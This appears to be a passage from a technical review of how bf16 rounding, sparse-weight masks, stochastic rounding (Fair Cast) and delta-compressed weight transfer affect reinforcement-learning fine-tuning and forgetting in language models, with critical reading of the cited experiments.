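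That outcome is unsurprising because the model computes with bf16 weights, so a master weight that stays within its rounding threshold has no effect on any answer, reward or gradient. Freezing loses something only for weights whose bf16 values changed for a while and then returned, which were about 8% of the total in the PRIME checkpoints. The experiment therefore shows that the changes that survive rounding are enough to reproduce the observed result, but leaves open whether the model would have learned more if the changes that rounding removed had reached it.

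### Masks chosen before training

A mask from a finished run can't save that run's compute. Zhu and colleagues built masks from the pretrained weights alone and used them to train the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on mathematics. One mask allowed only the principal weights to change, with the cutoff set so that these were half of the weights in the linear layers. A second allowed only the other half to change. A third allowed only weights of small magnitude, and a fourth combined the small weights with the non-principal ones. For comparison, they also trained the model with a random mask that had the same share of trainable weights in each layer as the combined mask.

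| Weights allowed to change | Share of linear-layer weights | Average score, 320 steps | Average score, 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

The scores are averages over four sets of mathematics problems. Zhu and colleagues also tracked the KL divergence from the starting model during training. It rose almost as it did in full training when they used the combined mask, but slowly when they used the principal mask, which they interpret as a sign that the principal mask was blocking progress. They conclude that the weights RL needs can be identified from the geometry of the pretrained model.

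The random mask did better than that conclusion suggests, coming within about two points of full training at both lengths. At 500 steps it trailed the combined mask by about 1.5 points. Nearly all of that difference came from AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems, where the combined mask scored 40.3 and the random one 34.7. On the other three sets the two masks were within half a point. The combined mask also beat full training on AIME 2024 by two points, so differences of this size may be noise. Zhu and colleagues report one run per mask and give no error bars. The tables also omit the model's score before training, so readers can't tell what share of the improvement each mask preserved.

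Two masks that each cover 74% of the weights share most of those weights, so their scores are unlikely to differ much, however the weights are chosen. A random mask of 50% would have been a better control for the principal mask, whose low score could be partly due to having fewer trainable weights. The clearest comparison is between the principal and non-principal masks, which have the same number of trainable weights. The non-principal mask scored about 1.5 points higher both times.

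Rounding could produce that lead too. Principal weights tend to be large, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ rounding removes most updates to them, and the served copy of a model that can change only those weights barely moves. Its KL divergence would rise slowly even if the principal directions were good ones to learn in. The mask of small weights, which uses no information about singular directions, scored higher than the non-principal mask at both lengths, although it also covered somewhat more weights. Repeating the principal-only run with an unrounded served copy would distinguish between rounding and geometry. If the model still learned slowly, geometry would be the better explanation.

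Evidence from other methods suggests that RL can use many different sets of weights. One example is the random subsets in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. In a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, LoRA matched full RL training even at rank one, although it freezes every original weight.

Training one subset of the weights successfully doesn't show that the other weights are useless, because many different subsets may each be sufficient. Suppose a model could learn a task equally well with either half of its weights. Freezing either half wouldn't hurt learning, so an experimenter who froze only one would wrongly conclude that it was useless. Training only the subnetwork shows that it is sufficient, but doesn't test whether it is necessary. To test that, an experimenter would have to freeze the subnetwork and train the weights that had stayed unchanged.

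### What the hidden updates contain

Researchers can measure the effect of the hidden updates by running the model with its master weights. Gao and Gao showed, with a single training step on logic puzzles, that these updates can greatly improve a model's accuracy.

They also measured how far apart the two copies drift over a whole run. For each token they took the ratio

π_master(token) / π_served(token),

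and averaged the absolute value of its logarithm. During training on mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, the average grew from about 0 to between 0.10 and 0.16. On the logic puzzles it reached about 0.45, which corresponds to a typical difference in probability of a factor of 1.6. RL software normally checks a different ratio, between the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler compute for the same answer. That ratio stayed within about 1% of equality throughout. The trainer also runs its forward pass with rounded weights, so the usual check compares two calculations that share the same rounding and can't detect the gap.

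The hidden updates can also make a model worse. Gao and Gao saved the master weights from several runs, converted them to different formats and tested each version on the same problems. HumanEval+ is a set of 164 programming problems, and in Countdown the model must reach a target number by combining given numbers.

| Task and rounding during training | bf16 | FP16 | FP8 made from bf16 | FP8 made from FP16 |
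|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, nearest value | 58.5% | 16.5% | 60.4% | 28.1% |
| Countdown, nearest value | 21.9% | 10.2% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| HumanEval+, stochastic | 64.6% | 62.2% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

In the top row, all four models come from one set of master weights. Converting to bf16 removes the hidden updates again, and the model performs as it did during training. FP16 is fine enough to keep many of them, and accuracy falls by 42 points. The FP16 model's answers also average 1,679 tokens, compared with 344 for the bf16 model. The weights outside the subnetwork are "effectively inert", as Mukherjee and colleagues described them, only as long as the model isn't stored in a format finer than bf16.

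Delayed feedback is a likely cause of the damage. The trainer computes each gradient on the served copy, so if a weight hasn't yet changed there, the gradients keep pushing it in the same direction even after its master copy has moved far enough. The master weights can then overshoot to values that were never tested for reward. This would also explain why one hidden step helped the model on the logic puzzles, while a hundred could harm it on programming problems.

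Most runs do not end with a large gap between the master and served models. Gao and Gao tested the master weights in nine runs with ordinary rounding. Five had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, but only two had one at the end. A gap can also close without intervention. In some runs, the master model was 30 points worse than the served model at one checkpoint and level with it 50 steps later.

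### Stochastic rounding

Both Gao and Gao and Nazemi and colleagues tried to let the hidden updates reach the served copy without giving up bf16. They replaced rounding to the nearest value with stochastic rounding, which chooses randomly between the two neighbouring values. If a master weight *w* lies between the bf16 values *w*⁻ and *w*⁺, it rounds

- up to *w*⁺ with probability *p* = (*w* − *w*⁻) / (*w*⁺ − *w*⁻);
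- down to *w*⁻ with probability 1 − *p*.

The average result is *w*⁻ + *p* · (*w*⁺ − *w*⁻), which is exactly *w*.

For a weight of 0.02502, the next bf16 value is about 1.2×10⁻⁴ higher. If one step raises the weight by 10⁻⁶, ordinary rounding always returns the old value, while stochastic rounding returns the higher value with a probability of about 0.8%. If a billion such weights each take that step, about 8 million of them jump by a whole gap, and the total movement in the served copy is the same as in the master copy. For any single weight, the rounding noise has a standard deviation about eleven times the size of the update. But the noise is independent from weight to weight and averages zero, so much of it cancels when the model sums the contributions of thousands of weights.

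Gao and Gao's method, Fair Cast, combines stochastic rounding with a trainer that computes the loss on the same rounded copy that generated the answers, then applies the gradient to the master weights. Both parts are necessary. When Gao and Gao used stochastic rounding for the sampler alone, the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 61% to 13% within 20 steps. Nazemi and colleagues found a milder form of this problem, in which rewards levelled off well below those of FP16. If the sampler and the trainer use different weights, the rounding noise enters the probability ratio in the RL objective, and clipping then acts on that noise.

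Fair Cast usually gave a better final result than ordinary rounding. Gao and Gao compared the two in 25 pairs of runs matched by seed, on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within one point in 6 and behind in 1. The mean gain was 6.1 points.

| Task and model | Pairs | Nearest value | Fair Cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, 1.7B | 3 | 33% | 57% |
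| Logic puzzles with the Muon optimizer, 1.7B | 2 | 90.7% | 98.8% |
| GSM8K, 0.6B | 3 | 71.3% | 76.4% |
| Programming (MBPP+), 1.7B | 4 | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH, levels 3–5), 0.6B | 3 | 50.6% | 53.3% |
| Nim, 1.7B | 1 | 57.0% | 58.0% |
| List functions, 1.7B | 1 | 66.8% | 52.3% |

The zebra puzzles, in which the model works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, account for most of the mean gain. With ordinary rounding, all three runs rose to about 57% and then collapsed as the answers grew longer and hit the length limit. Three Fair Cast runs avoided this and ended between 62% and 70%, but a fourth, which repeated one of the seeds, fell to 34% in its last 15 steps. The published mean gain of 6.1 points appears to leave out the fourth run, since including it would lower the mean to about 5. The 22 pairs on other tasks have a mean gain of about 2.5 points.

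Fair Cast did worse than ordinary rounding only on the list-function task, where the model has to infer a rule from examples. By step 29 the model had stopped reasoning and was writing only bare answers. Gao and Gao suggest that the delay caused by ordinary rounding had kept the model from committing too early to whatever the latest rewards favoured. To test this, they restored a delay of a chosen length by serving a running average of the master weights, again with stochastic rounding. Accuracy rose to about 71% on two seeds, above the result with ordinary rounding. So the small updates helped on this task too, provided they reached the model gradually.

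The count of 18 wins overstates the strength of the evidence. Gao and Gao estimate that the difference between two final scores has a standard error of about 3 points on a test of 512 problems and 6 points on one of 128, so many of the individual wins could be due to chance. Several configurations had only one seed, all the runs used the same training code, and no model had more than 4 billion parameters. A gain that appears in most tasks is still better evidence than a gain in any single comparison.

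Nazemi and colleagues trained larger models, with 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. In each case the reward with stochastic rounding followed the FP16 curve closely. Models trained in ordinary bf16 learned more slowly at first but usually caught up on the test problems. Gao and Gao saw the same pattern on Nim, a game of taking stones from heaps. Fair Cast led by 10 to 30 points for the first 100 steps and by one point at the end. In these cases rounding delayed learning but did not change how much the model eventually learned.

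A higher learning rate can also make up for the delay. Nazemi and colleagues found that ordinary bf16 at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁶ learned about as fast as FP16 at 10⁻⁶, but it changed the model's answers more. Once rewards passed 0.7, its KL divergence from the starting model was about 1.5 times that of FP16 at the same reward, whereas the divergence with stochastic rounding stayed close to that of FP16.

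Both papers are recent preprints, and other groups have yet to reproduce the results. In their main experiments, Nazemi and colleagues test only mathematics, and they describe no repeat runs with different seeds. The two papers provide good evidence that hidden updates affect how fast a model learns. The evidence that these updates also affect what the model can do by the end of training comes mainly from the zebra puzzles and a few other tasks with small models.

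### Sending only the weights that changed

Large RL systems often run the trainer and the samplers on separate machines, and the trainer has to send out new weights after every few steps. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a run spread over several locations in which sending a 32-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes on average. Their method, PULSESync, uses the fact that about 99% of the bf16 values are the same from one step to the next:

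1. The trainer compares the new bf16 copy with the previous one, bit by bit.
2. It lists the positions that differ and the new value at each position.
3. It stores each position as the distance from the one before, which takes less space, and compresses the list.
4. Each sampler decompresses the list and overwrites those positions in its own copy.

The list contains new values rather than differences, so the samplers do no arithmetic and no rounding errors build up. Each sampler ends up with the same bits as it would after a full transfer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Miahi and Belilovsky estimate about 140 MB per transfer instead of 14 GB. In live training over the public internet, transfers averaged 108 MB, and checksums confirmed that every copy was identical.

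PULSESync is lossless compared with sending the whole bf16 copy, but rounding has already removed the small updates from that copy, so losslessness doesn't show whether those updates matter. A run with PULSESync learns exactly as fast as a run with full transfers, and any delay from rounding is the same in both. The small updates stay in the trainer's master weights until they add up to a change large enough to appear in the bf16 copy, so PULSESync doesn't discard them.

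A related method, PULSELoCo, gives some indication of how delaying small updates affects learning. Four trainers work separately for several steps and then combine their changes. Each sends only the changes that would alter a bf16 value, about 4–5% of them, and keeps the rest in a 32-bit buffer for the next round. Miahi and Belilovsky compared it with DiLoCo, which sends every change. PULSELoCo sometimes improved more slowly at first but caught up as the buffered changes accumulated and were sent. By the end, the difference between the two methods was within the variation between seeds on all four models. Discarding the buffered changes after each round would test directly whether the small changes are needed.

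Stochastic rounding makes this kind of compression less effective. Gao and Gao report that between 2% and 15% of the served weights change per step under Fair Cast, compared with 0.4–0.5% under ordinary rounding. They estimate that lists of changes would compress 5 to 30 times less. Developers therefore have to weigh faster learning per step against smaller transfers.

### Forgetting

RL tends to damage a model's earlier abilities less than SFT does, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this may be because RL changes far fewer weights. If they are right, the unchanged weights matter because they preserve those abilities.

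Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether sparse updates protect a model from forgetting and concluded that they don't. In their experiments, the best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one, measured on prompts from the new task. A single curve fitted to the RL and SFT runs together accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96) in a toy task with a small image classifier, and 71% in language models. When they trained in float32, the updates were no longer sparse, but performance didn't change. If that includes performance on the earlier tasks, sparsity can't be what protects a model from forgetting.

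Shenfeld and colleagues also used the toy task to test whether RL itself is needed. They constructed training labels that solved the new task with the smallest possible KL divergence, and the model forgot less after SFT on those labels than after RL. This suggests that RL's advantage comes from training on the model's own answers, which tends to lead to a nearby solution. The evidence for language models is weaker because it is correlational, and an R² of 0.71 leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

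KL divergence should predict forgetting better than the number of changed weights does, because forgetting is a change in what the model writes, and the number of changed weights is a poor guide to that. Zhu and colleagues' rotations changed almost every weight in two matrices without affecting the output, whereas Gao and Gao's single step changed few bf16 values but greatly changed the answers of the 32-bit model.

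Gao and Gao also ran a small test of forgetting. After training on competition-level mathematics, a model trained with ordinary rounding and one trained with Fair Cast both scored 83% on GSM8K, although Fair Cast had changed many more stored weights at each step. The school mathematics in GSM8K is close to the training task, so the test could easily miss damage to other abilities.

Stochastic rounding could provide a better test. It changes more stored weights per step than ordinary rounding at twice the learning rate, but reaches the same reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting model. The run with stochastic rounding should therefore forget less if KL divergence determines forgetting, and more if the number of changed weights does. Nazemi and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both kinds of run, so scoring their saved models on unrelated tasks would show which prediction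 is right.
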